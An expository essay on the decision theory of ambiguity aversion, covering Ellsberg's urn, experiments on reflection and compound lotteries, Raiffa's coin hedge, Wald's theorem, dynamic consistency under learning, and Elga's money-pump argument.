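4. If the ball is not yellow, red-or-yellow pays exactly what red pays, and black-or-yellow pays exactly what black pays. If it is yellow, they both pay $100.
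5. So a bettor who prefers red to black should also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

The argument is persuasive largely because the ball has only one colour. Goods that people consume together can change each other's value, as when someone prefers beer to wine with a curry but wine to beer with cheese. But the bettor never receives the prize for yellow together with the prize for red or black, so it is hard to see how one prize could make the other more attractive.

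Ellsberg answered that a common payoff can change how much the bettor knows about the odds. If b is again the chance of black, adding a $100 prize on yellow raises each bet's chance of winning by the same unknown amount, 2/3 − b. This makes the bet on red ambiguous and removes the ambiguity from the bet on black.

On this view the argument goes wrong at step 3. If the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is red is 30/(30 + the number of black balls), which could be anything from 1/3 to 1. So even the bet on red has unknown odds once we set yellow aside. The bettor likes the bet on red because its odds are known, but they are known only for the bet as a whole.

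Bayesians reply that known odds have no value in themselves. If a bettor's best estimate of b is 1/3, then as far as the bettor can tell, both bets offer the same chance of $100, and the firmness of the estimate doesn't affect the prize. Defenders of the common choices answer that such a bettor has no single best estimate, and that supplying one assumes what the Bayesian set out to prove. Neither side has a premise here that the other must accept, so both have appealed to what people think after considering the arguments.

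### What people choose on reflection

Zappia's *Rationality under uncertainty* (2018) traces this appeal to Savage, who asked his readers how they would react if they noticed themselves violating his axioms. He had faced the question in Paris in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais showed him a pair of choices between gambles with known odds and his answers violated his own sure-thing principle. On reflection he reversed one of them and said that he had corrected an error. But he accepted that someone whose conflicting preferences survive reflection must abandon or modify the principle. By that standard, Ellsberg's report that Savage stood by his urn choices in 1958 is awkward for Savage, and Zappia found no sign in his publications or archived letters that he ever denied it.

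Howard Raiffa, who defended the axioms against Ellsberg in 1961, had tried similar bets on his students. Those who at first violated the axioms obeyed them when he reframed the problems, and he concluded that people need to learn how to deal with uncertainty. Later experiments gave his conclusion less support. Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1968, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, showed their subjects written arguments for and against Ellsberg's choices, and ambiguity aversion often persisted. Slovic and Tversky also tested Allais's gambles. Each subject read an argument against their first choice and then chose again, and the most common pattern was still to violate the sure-thing principle. But there were only 29 subjects, and the choices were hypothetical.

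A recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the Allais test with 147 people and real money. At the start, 60 violated the sure-thing principle. After reading Savage's side of the argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it after reading Allais's side, so the number of violators rose from 60 to 61.

In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported results more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, and 83% chose the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then violated it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the axiom.

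These two experiments used gambles with known odds, so they test the sure-thing principle in general, not the preference for known odds over unknown ones. They also suggest that many people have no settled view that reflection would reveal, since a short written argument moved over a third of the Osnabrück subjects on each side. Itzhak Gilboa, one of the economists who axiomatized the maxmin rule, calls a choice irrational for a person only if analyzing it would make them want to change it. By that definition, some people are rational to obey the principle and others to break it.

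### Unknown odds or complicated odds

People might also stand by a choice because they misunderstand the odds. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- For urn 3, the experimenter drew one of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10, and put in that many red balls.
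- For urn 4, the experimenter drew one of two tickets, numbered 0 and 10, so the balls were either all red or all black.

Only urn 2 is ambiguous. The number of red balls in urn 3 averages five, so the chance of drawing red is one half, as it is in urn 4. Someone who works out these overall chances *reduces* each compound lottery (a lottery over lotteries) to a simple one, and should value urns 1, 3 and 4 equally.

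Each subject bet on a colour in each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer for each bet. Subjects sold at the offer if it was above their price and otherwise kept the bet, so they could not gain by misstating the price. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars per urn for 104 subjects and 20 dollars for another 38, whom Halevy recruited to check the results at higher stakes.

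Of these 142 subjects, 23 gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and 22 of those 23 also priced the ambiguous urn the same as urn 1. If the two patterns were unrelated, we would expect only about 4 or 5 of the 23 to do so. Of the other 119, who did not reduce the compound lotteries, 113 priced the ambiguous urn differently from urn 1.

A Bayesian can take this to show that Ellsberg's bettors have trouble with chances that come in stages. Everyone has full information about urn 3, so a person who values it less is not responding to a lack of information. If the same trouble explains the bettors' dislike of urn 2, their choices can't be defended as a response to a lack of information either.

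But the link may be weaker than it looks. Halevy counted people as neutral towards ambiguity only if they set exactly equal prices for urns 1 and 2, and as reducing compound lotteries only if they did the same for urns 1, 3 and 4. Someone who set prices carelessly would fail both tests, so carelessness alone would produce some association. He also found two patterns, about equally common, among those who did not reduce the lotteries. Some people valued urns 1 and 4 alike and urn 3 less, while others preferred urn 1 to urn 3 and urn 3 to urn 4, so no single mistake explains the results.

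Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker relation. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not neutral to ambiguity. Those non-neutral subjects all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample, so bad arithmetic cannot easily explain their attitude. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the subjects, who were students and policy makers, reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were objective and simple enough. Attitudes to compound and ambiguous bets were linked much more strongly when people had to supply the second layer of probabilities themselves.

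The way experimenters pay their subjects may also affect whether people reduce compound lotteries. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found that people failed to do so when they were paid for one choice out of 40, but not when each person made a single choice. Halevy paid out on every urn, though each of his subjects also made several decisions. The evidence supports the Bayesian diagnosis for some, but not all, people who avoid unknown odds.

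### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa had another argument, which does not depend on intuitions about common payoffs. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) presents it with two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn has 49 white and 51 black balls, and the unknown urn could have white and black balls in any proportion. The bettor can bet on white from the known urn or on either colour from the unknown urn, for the same prize. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds may bet on the known urn, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did when the known urn held only 49 red balls.

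Raiffa's advice is to toss a fair coin and bet on the unknown urn, on white if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds w white balls, the chance of winning is

½ × w/100 + ½ × (100 − w)/100 = ½,

whatever w is. The known urn offers only 0.49. Anyone who takes it turns down a better chance in every possible composition of the unknown urn.

The maxmin rule gives the same ranking as Raiffa here. With a prize of utility 100, it rates the coin plan at 50 and the known urn at 49, because the coin is the kind of hedge that Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom allows for. Raiffa's argument is therefore an objection to people who take the known urn when they could toss the coin, but not to the maxmin rule.

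The hedge depends on whether the urn is filled before or after the coin toss. If the urn is filled first, the bettor has an even chance of winning whatever its composition. If the bettor tosses first and nature then chooses the composition, the worst urn has no white balls after heads and no black balls after tails, so the coin plan has a maxmin rating of 0 and the known urn again rates higher. An experimenter who could fill the urn after seeing the coin could actually choose the worst composition each time. Quantilizers, which also choose at random, depend on a similar condition.

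In Ellsberg's set-up the urn is filled before the coin is tossed, so before the toss the bettor has an even chance of winning. After the toss, they hold an ordinary bet on white or on black, with unknown odds. If they can still switch to the known urn, the same aversion to ambiguity that made the coin attractive may lead them to switch. So the coin helps only people who will abide by the result, and whether they should is a question about choices over time.

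Ellsberg also replied, in his doctoral thesis, that letting people mix their bets in this way removes the ambiguity and so creates a different experiment. In his 1961 paper he had noted that he never invited bettors to choose both a colour and an urn freely. The difference matters because someone who must choose between red and black at the three-colour urn cannot use yellow to hedge black. Tossing a coin to choose between red and black wins with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × b, where b is the unknown proportion of black balls. This could be as low as 1/6, while betting on red wins with probability 1/3.

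### Wald's theorem and the prior that fits

Raiffa's coin illustrates a general result from statistics. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Abraham Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any decision procedure there is one that minimizes expected loss for some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be.

Two possible compositions of the unknown urn, all white and all black, are enough to show why. We can write each option as a pair of percentages, the chance of winning if the balls are all white and the chance if they are all black. Betting on white from the unknown urn gives (100, 0), betting on black from it gives (0, 100), and the known urn gives (49, 49). None of these options is better than another in both cases. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets on the unknown urn adds every point on the line between (100,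 0) and (0, 100), depending on the coin's bias. A fair coin gives (50, 50), which is better than the known urn in both cases.

An option that no such mixture beats lies on the upper edge of the region formed by all the mixtures. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge without cutting into the region. The slope of the line gives weights for the two compositions, and with those weights as the prior, the option has the highest expected utility available. For example, if the known urn had 51 white balls, it would lie on the edge at (51, 51), and a Bayesian who thought the two compositions equally likely would choose it.

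Kuzmics's (2017) *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* applies the theorem to ambiguity. An agent who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if maximizing expected utility for some prior. This holds even for an agent who uses Wald's worst-case rule.

Greinecker and Kuzmics apply this to financial markets, where economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people hold no shares. In their example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit. If the trader thinks the chance of the value 1 lies somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, then under the maxmin rule the trader does not trade at any price between −½ and ½. But suppose the trader places a *limit order*, which fixes in advance how much to buy or sell at each price, and the price is equally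 likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the final value.

Instead of staying out when the price is between −½ and ½, the trader could buy one unit whenever it is between −½ and 0 and sell one whenever it is between 0 and ½. Each happens a quarter of the time, at an average price of −¼ for the purchases and ¼ for the sales. The purchases and sales cancel out on average, so the final value of the asset does not affect the average gain, which is ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = 1/8 in either state. Staying out is therefore dominated, and an ambiguity-averse trader who commits to an order in advance will trade like a Bayesian. The result covers the maxmin, variational, multiplier and smooth rules, though it does not cover a few models that allow people to choose options that are worse in every state.

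This is a large concession for the defender of ambiguity aversion. In a single decision where people can randomize freely and bind themselves to the outcome, an ambiguity-averse person who avoids dominated options will make only choices that a Bayesian could also have made, so the aversion makes no visible difference.

But it does not follow that the person has a prior, because the prior that fits one decision need not fit the next. Suppose a maxmin bettor allows for every composition of the three-colour urn, and we offer a choice between $99 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. The bettor takes the $99 on red, and tossing a coin to choose between the bets would only lower the worst-case expected payoff. We then offer, as a separate decision, $99 on black-or-yellow or $100 on red-or-yellow, and the bettor takes the $99 on black-or-yellow. A Bayesian could choose red only if the chance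 of black were at most 0.33, and black-or-yellow only if it were at least 0.34, so no single prior fits both choices.

The bettor's two choices together pay exactly $99 whatever the colour of the ball, while the two bets they turned down together pay exactly $100. If the bettor had treated the two offers as a single decision, they would have taken the sure $100 under the maxmin rule. How much Wald's theorem requires of a person therefore depends on how many choices they have to treat as one. A Bayesian will say that people should treat all their choices as one, but most people cannot list their future choices, let alone commit to a plan for them all.

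### Robustness and the menu of options

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts the Bayesian's independence axiom, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for mixtures, but rejects the requirement of a single prior. He objects that the usual models only relax an axiom, without giving us a way to distinguish a reasoned response to poor evidence from an arbitrary habit, such as treating two sources of uncertainty differently for no reason.

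In his account, a person with poor evidence has a set of reasonable priors, and prefers one act to another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. Where the priors rank the acts differently, the person suspends judgement. Independence then holds, because mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, never changes which does better under any prior. *Completeness*, the requirement that a person be able to rank any two acts, fails.

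People must still choose when they have suspended judgement. Nehring argues that they should choose *robustly*, which means treating the reasonable priors even-handedly and not relying on one of them arbitrarily. His main illustration is a version of Pascal's wager with m rival gods. A secular life has a utility of 0 if no god exists and −10 if one does. A life of faith has a utility of −1 if no god exists, 9 if the believer has picked the right god and −11 if the believer has picked the wrong one. The evidence is the same for every god.

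Nothing favours one faith over the others, so the choice among them might as well be random, though any one may look attractive because it offers a chance of 9 and is only slightly worse than the secular life if there is no god. If some god exists, a random choice among m faiths has an expected utility of −11 + 20/m, which is below the secular life's −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. Since faith is also worse if there is no god, he concludes that the secular life is the better choice.

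This reasoning depends on the other faiths being available. If a repressive state allowed only one religion, the choice would no longer be symmetrical, and the argument would not count against that religion. So the right choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Another of his examples, which shows the reversal explicitly, has three states about which the person knows nothing. The person can either do nothing or choose g, which gains 3 in the first state and loses 2 in the others.

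- Suppose the menu also contains the same bet on the second state and the same bet on the third. Nothing favours any of the three bets, and picking one at random loses an average of 1/3 in every state. So the robust choice is to do nothing.
- Suppose instead that the menu contains g, doing nothing and a bigger bet that gains 5 in the first state and loses 5 in the others. By independence, subtracting g's payoffs from every option should not change the choice. Doing nothing becomes (−3, 2, 2), g becomes (0, 0, 0) and the bigger bet becomes (2, −3, −3). The two outer options are now mirror images, since one bets against the first state and the other bets on it at the same stakes. An even mixture of them loses ½ in every state, so the robust choice is g.

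Many decision theorists would call this reversal plainly inconsistent. A diner who prefers an apple to a pear should not switch to the pear because the basket also contains a mango. Nehring accepts this for judgements about how good the options are, but he holds that a person who has suspended judgement makes no such judgement and is only asking which choice from this menu has the most even-handed support. The reply is coherent, but it requires giving up consistent choice. Someone who finds that as hard as giving up independence may prefer to adopt a single prior, even an arbitrary one, and keep both.

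This account only partly supports Ellsberg's bettors. A person who insists on one ranking of acts for all menus has to give up independence, and Nehring shows that this leads to a version of the maxmin rule. He calls ambiguity aversion of this kind "semi-rational". The rule he proposes for robust choice, which he expects to prove too simple, recommends tossing a fair coin between two acts that the reasonable priors rank differently. At the three-colour urn, a person who allows for every composition would toss a coin between red and black. Their chance of winning could then be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, although betting on red offers a known 1/3.

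## What happens when an ambiguity-averse agent learns something

The common choices at the urn are harder to defend when the bettor can learn something before the bet pays out. Suppose a maxmin bettor who allows for every composition of the three-colour urn chooses black-or-yellow, which she rates at 66.7, over red-or-yellow, which she rates at 33.3. Someone then draws the ball, tells her that it is not yellow, and lets her switch bets.

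The bettor can rate the bets again by updating each prior in the set by Bayes' rule and then applying the maxmin rule to the results. Economists call this *prior-by-prior updating*. If the urn holds n black balls, 30 + n balls are not yellow. Since 30 of those are red, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + n).

| Black balls in the urn | Chance the ball is not yellow | Chance of red if it is not yellow | Chance of black if it is not yellow |
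|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 45 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 60 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Once the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet on black-or-yellow can win only if the ball is black. There may be no black balls, so the bet's rating falls from 66.7 to 0. The rating of red-or-yellow stays at 33.3, because the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the bettor now prefers red-or-yellow. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid $100 and tied. The bettor could therefore have worked out in advance that they would rank red-or-yellow at least as high as black-or-yellow whatever they learned. Preferring black-or-yellow beforehand, despite knowing this, is a *preference reversal*.

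The reversal also occurs with less extreme urns and with rules other than maxmin. A maxmin bettor who thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls first rates black-or-yellow at 66.7 and red-or-yellow at 50. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the bettor rates them at 33.3 and 40. A smooth bettor who gives equal weight to urns with 0 and 60 black balls, and transforms expected utility by the square root, also reverses. A ball that is not yellow is three times as likely to come from the urn with 60, so the weights move to ¼ and ¾. The bettor then rates red at ¼ × √100 + ¾ × √33.3 = 6.83 and black at ¾ × √66.7 = 6.12, although they rated black-or-yellow higher before the news.

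### Two principles and a theorem

*Dynamic consistency* is the requirement that learning should not overturn one's earlier preferences in this way. In its usual form, if a person will rank X at least as high as Y whatever they learn, they should rank X at least as high now, and strictly higher if some answer they might hear would make them strictly prefer it. *Learning Elimination*, which economists usually call consequentialism, is the assumption that took Savage from his businessman to the sure-thing principle, that payoffs in states the evidence has ruled out no longer matter. Nobody who accepts both principles can make both of Ellsberg's common choices:

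1. Suppose the bettor prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.
2. If the ball turns out to be yellow, the two bets tie.
3. By dynamic consistency, the bettor must therefore prefer black-or-yellow after hearing that the ball is not yellow.
4. By Learning Elimination, the prize for yellow no longer matters at that point, so the bettor must also prefer the plain bet on black to the plain bet on red.
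5. Those two bets also tie if the ball is yellow, so by dynamic consistency the bettor must prefer black to red before hearing anything. But the common choice is red.

Some economists have proposed *maximum likelihood updating*, in which the person keeps only the priors that made the news most likely. This moves the reversal to the other pair of bets but doesn't remove it. If the news is "not yellow", the person keeps only the prior on which the urn has 60 black balls. Black then beats red by 66.7 to 33.3, so a bettor who chose black-or-yellow will be happy to stay with it, but one who chose red over black will now want to switch to black.

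Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*, proved a general result of this kind. If a person satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, and their preferences stay dynamically consistent as they learn, their beliefs must form a single prior that they update by Bayes' rule. Ellsberg's bettors have no such prior. The theorem does not require all of Learning Elimination, since it lets updated beliefs depend on what an act would have paid in the states now ruled out. But it uses a demanding form of dynamic consistency, under which news must preserve the person's ranking of all acts that agree on the ruled-out states. Requiring only that the best plan remain the best leaves more room for ambiguity aversion.

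### What the reversal costs

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that examples like this one show the common choices to be a mistake, because economists who accept them as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying attention to sunk costs or avoiding information. Their worked examples are in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, and carry over easily to the 90-ball urn. Which of these behaviours the bettor shows depends on how they deal with their own change of mind.

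A *naive* bettor ignores that they may later change their mind. Suppose the bettor can have a red-or-yellow ticket for free, or pay $1 for a ticket that lets them choose between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The naive bettor plans to choose black-or-yellow, which has a rating of 65.7 after the fee, and so pays the dollar. If the ball is not yellow, they change their mind and take red-or-yellow. If it is yellow, both bets pay the same. Whatever the ball's colour, the bettor ends up with $1 less than the free ticket would have paid. This is a small *money pump*, a series of choices in which an agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept.

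A *sophisticated* bettor predicts the change of mind and plans around it. This bettor takes the free ticket and keeps the dollar, but will pay to avoid hearing about the ball. If they hold black-or-yellow, can swap it at any time and learn nothing, they keep a bet they rate at 66.7. If they learn whether the ball is yellow, they end up with the payoffs of red-or-yellow, which they rate at 33.3. So they would give up as much as 33.3 to stay ignorant. A Bayesian never pays to avoid information, because they can ignore news they expect to be useless. The sophisticated bettor can't count on ignoring it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to a statistician who refuses to look at data, and find it especially strange in people who dislike ambiguity because they lack information.

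A *resolute* bettor sticks to the original plan. Suppose the bettor can first pay $30 for a bet that wins $100 if the ball is yellow. They then hear whether it is yellow and, if it is not, choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. Paying and planning to choose black gives them $100 if the ball is black or yellow, which is rated 36.7 after subtracting the $30. Without the payment, the best plan is red, rated 33.3. So the bettor pays and later chooses black. At a price of $40, they would have refused and later chosen red. Yet once they learn that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent.

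The resolute bettor's later choice depends on what yellow would have paid, so the bettor breaks Learning Elimination, but "sunk cost" is not quite the right name for this. Taking $30 off every payoff lowers every maxmin rating by 30 and changes no ranking. A bettor who received the yellow prize as a gift would also choose black, and one who had paid $30 for nothing would choose red. Under some other rules, such as the smooth model with a square root, taking the same sum off every payoff can change a ranking by itself, and the sunk-cost charge is then literally true.

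### Sets of priors that fit the news

Defenders of ambiguity aversion have responded to these results by changing the set of priors, changing how the bettor updates, or accepting the reversal. Epstein and Schneider change the set of priors in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002). They prove that a person who follows the maxmin rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is *rectangular* and the person updates it prior by prior.

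A prior for the urn has two parts, the chance that the ball is not yellow and the chance that it is red if it is not yellow. When the bettor will hear whether the ball is yellow, a set of priors is rectangular if combining the first part of any prior in the set with the second part of any other always gives a prior in the set. The bettor's set is not rectangular. If the urn has 60 black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1, and if it has no black balls, the chance of red given "not yellow" is 1. Combining these gives a prior under which the ball is certain to be red, which contradicts what the bettor knows about the urn.

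Epstein and Schneider would add such priors until the set is rectangular. The bettor's ratings before the news then become 0 for black-or-yellow, because one added prior makes red certain, and 33.3 for red-or-yellow. These ratings stay the same after the bettor hears "not yellow", so there is no reversal and no reason to avoid the news. But the bettor now prefers red-or-yellow from the start, so the theory no longer explains one of the choices it was supposed to explain.

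Epstein and Schneider point this out themselves, using an example in which the bettor thinks there are between 15 and 45 balls of the unknown colour. The rectangular set gives red a chance of up to 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, so the bet on black or yellow falls from 66.7 to 44.4, while the bet on red or yellow stays at 50. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, and recommend their model for others.

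In one of those other cases, a quantity rises or falls by one unit each period, and the person knows only that the chance of a rise is between, say, 40% and 60%. If the chance in one period tells the person nothing about the chance in the next, any combination of the two is possible, so the set of priors is already rectangular. In the urn, having more black balls makes "not yellow" more likely and makes red less likely given "not yellow". Combining these probabilities freely ignores that link. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of probabilities a person considers possible can differ from the set used for choosing, because the set used for choosing also reflects planning ahead. That distinction is fair, but it means the larger set no longer describes what the bettor believes about the urn.

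Rectangularity also depends on which news the bettor expects. If the bettor will hear whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular, because every prior in it gives red a chance of 1/3. Black-or-yellow is worth 100 if the ball is not red and 0 if it is, so its rating beforehand is still 66.7. Two bettors with the same information about the same urn could therefore need different sets of priors because they expect different news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to models that work only for convenient kinds of news, since learning that a ball is not yellow is nothing unusual and a theory of rational choice should cover it. The smooth model has the same limitation. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that it can satisfy both dynamic consistency and Learning Elimination only under a condition similar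 to rectangularity.

### Updates that protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) keeps both of Ellsberg's choices and gives up Learning Elimination. The bettor updates only some of the priors, chosen so that the original plan remains the best one.

Suppose the bettor planned to bet on black-or-yellow and hears that the ball is not yellow. The bettor keeps only the priors with at least 30 black balls, under which black is at least as likely as red. The chance of black is then between 1/2 and 2/3, so black rates 50 and red 33.3, and the bettor doesn't want to switch. If the bettor planned to bet on red alone, they instead keep the priors with at most 30 black balls, so red rates 50 and black 0. In both cases the bettor carries out the plan, so they won't lose the dollar or pay to avoid the news.

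Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version of this approach discards fewer priors, keeping every composition with 15 or more black balls (on the scale of this urn). That is enough for the bettor to rate black and red equally, at 33.3. But Hanany and Klibanoff also let the bettor choose at random. Tossing a coin between red and black would now win half the time whatever the composition, so a bettor who rates both bets at 33.3 would toss the coin instead of betting on black. If the bettor keeps only compositions with 30 or more black balls, the bet on black also rates 50, and the coin is no better.

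This bettor's conclusion from the news depends on a payoff that the news has ruled out. After "not yellow", they act as if there are at least 30 black balls if yellow would have paid $100, and at most 30 if it would have paid nothing. With only these two bets, they could avoid this by keeping only the prior with exactly 30 black balls, which would protect both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a third option can make this impossible. Suppose the bettor can also choose a hedge that pays $60 if the ball is not yellow and the same as the other bets if it is.

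- With $100 on yellow, the hedge has a rating of 60, so the bettor still plans on black-or-yellow at 66.7.
- With nothing on yellow, it has a rating of 20, so the bettor still plans on red at 33.3.
- After "not yellow", the hedge is a sure $60. To keep to black, the bettor must now give it a chance of at least 0.6, which takes 45 or more black balls. To keep to red, the bettor must give red a chance of at least 0.6, which takes 20 or fewer black balls.

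The same person, with the same news about the same urn, has to act as if it holds at least 45 black balls in one case and at most 20 in the other, so no composition belongs to both sets.

Hanany and Klibanoff see this as a consequence of the common choices. The bettor valued black partly because of what it added to yellow, and if that was reasonable before the news, a consistent person will still take it into account afterwards. The economist Mark Machina defended this approach to choices over time in 1989. Updating in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of priors from AI alignment research, also depends on payoffs in states that the evidence has ruled out.

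Hanany and Klibanoff's consistency condition also requires only that the best plan remain at least as good as the other options that were available. They prove that no way of updating sets of priors can always preserve the ranking of the options the person did not choose, or always keep a strict preference for the plan from weakening into a tie.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to calling the result a belief. In economic models people change their beliefs in response to facts, but this bettor also changes them to suit a plan. They ask how the bettor could justify throwing out some priors in one case but not in the other, when the set was supposed to represent the bettor's uncertainty about the urn. They also point out that the method doesn't help the bettor decide what to do after the news, because it requires a complete plan in advance and the update only confirms that plan. A Bayesian can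 wait for the news and work out the best action for that case alone, which saves a lot of work when there are many things one might learn.

These objections matter less to someone who regards the pruned set as a record of a commitment rather than a belief. They can say they still think the urn may hold anything from 0 to 60 black balls, but are carrying out a plan they had good reason to make. They then have to explain why that reason still applies now that the plan no longer offers the known 2/3 chance of winning that made it attractive.

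### Living with the reversal

Sophisticated bettors keep both Learning Elimination and the common choices, but give up dynamic consistency. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi developed this approach in 2006. The bettor predicts what their later self will choose, then picks the best plan that this later self will carry out. As a result, the bettor at the 90-ball urn would give up 33.3 to stay ignorant.

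Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject two comparisons with people who have good reasons to limit their own options. A player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent, but the bettor at the urn has no opponent. A smoker who wants to quit may throw the cigarettes away, because reflection cannot remove a physical craving. People construct their own representation of uncertainty, however, and can replace it if it leads them to pay to avoid information. But replacing it does not supply the missing evidence. A bettor who found no grounds for favouring one composition of the urn over another still has none after reflection, so if they adopt a single prior to escape the reversal, they have chosen it for convenience.

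Some writers go further and deny that the reversal is a fault. Before the news, black-or-yellow has a known chance of 2/3 because the black and yellow balls add up to 60. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet wins only if the ball is black, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The news has added ambiguity to the bet, so it is not surprising that an ambiguity-averse person likes it less.

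One way to make this precise is to require dynamic consistency only for preferences that every prior supports. As *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) recounts, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci showed that if a person's unanimous preferences satisfy dynamic consistency and Learning Elimination, the person must update prior by prior. At the urn, the preference for black-or-yellow was not unanimous, because red-or-yellow wins more often if there are fewer than 30 black balls. The preference came from caution, so it can change when news changes which bets are ambiguous. A preference for black-or-yellow over the same bet with a $90 prize is unanimous, and no news will reverse it.

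This explains why the reversal need not be a contradiction in the bettor's beliefs. But a naive bettor of this kind still pays the dollar, and a sophisticated one still pays up to 33.3 to avoid the news.

Hill (2020) argues that ambiguity aversion conflicts with dynamic consistency only because economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly. On his account, dynamic consistency is about plans, and people plan for the contingencies they expect to face. Someone who ranks the four bets without expecting to hear anything about the ball has made no plan for the news that it is not yellow, so has no plan to break. This fits the usual experiment, in which nobody offers the bettor any news. The argument is less help to a bettor who knows from the start that the news is coming and has to rank the bets with it in mind. If they do so by working backwards from their later choices, they will prefer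 red-or-yellow, just as with a rectangular set.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rejoinder

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a person can't defend the common choices as rational in a single decision while ignoring their consequences over time. They borrow Gilboa's test of whether a person would stand by a choice after analyzing it. Ellsberg's bettors often pass this test when they see only the four bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think they would fail it if they also saw the free ticket they turned down and the sum they would pay not to hear about the ball.

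They also explain why the choices seem sensible. Most people who offer us a bet in ordinary life know more than we do or can influence the odds, as a used-car dealer does. Assuming the worst is wise in such cases, and people carry the habit into the laboratory, where the draw from the urn isn't rigged against them. On this account, caution is a mistake unless somebody could be working against the bettor. Models of ambiguity aversion treat caution as a matter of taste in either case.

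The claim about regret is a prediction that Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not test. Many people kept their choices at the urn after experimenters showed them arguments against those choices, but the arguments concerned single decisions. The explanation from habit is plausible and would account for the common choices without giving up any of Savage's axioms, but it does not show that every other reason for caution is mistaken. A bettor who accepts it completely still needs a prior for the number of black balls, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that where beliefs come from is an important question that nobody has yet answered satisfactorily.

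## The money-pump argument

Ambiguity-averse agents can also do badly over a series of choices when no news arrives between them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and decides on B immediately after deciding on A. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, whether or not H is true.

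Suppose the agent thinks the chance of H could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst prior for A puts the chance at 0.9, which gives 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 15 = −7.5. The worst prior for B puts it at 0.1, with the same result. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a maxmin agent who rates each bet by itself refuses both and misses the sure $5 from taking both. (Elga's own range runs from 0.1 to 0.8, which raises the rating of A to −5 and changes nothing else.) A Bayesian would never refuse both, because A has a positive expected value if the chance of H is below 0.6, and B does if it is above 0.4, so at least one bet is worth taking on any prior.

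Elga compares the missed $5 to a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts although together they lose money whatever happens. In both cases, another available series of choices would have left the agent with more money in every state. But repeated Dutch books can ruin an agent, whereas someone who keeps refusing Elga's bets stays where they started. Nobody profits from the refusals either. Whoever offers the two bets would lose $5 if the agent accepted both, so a bookmaker has no reason to seek out such an agent. The refusals seem wasteful, but they do not make the agent exploitable.

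The maxmin rule also doesn't require refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). An agent who already holds A adds B, because holding both guarantees $5 and the agent rates A alone at −7.5. An agent who has refused A rates B at −7.5 and refuses that too. An agent who foresees all this takes A, because taking it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing. Only an agent who evaluates each bet in isolation forgoes the $5.

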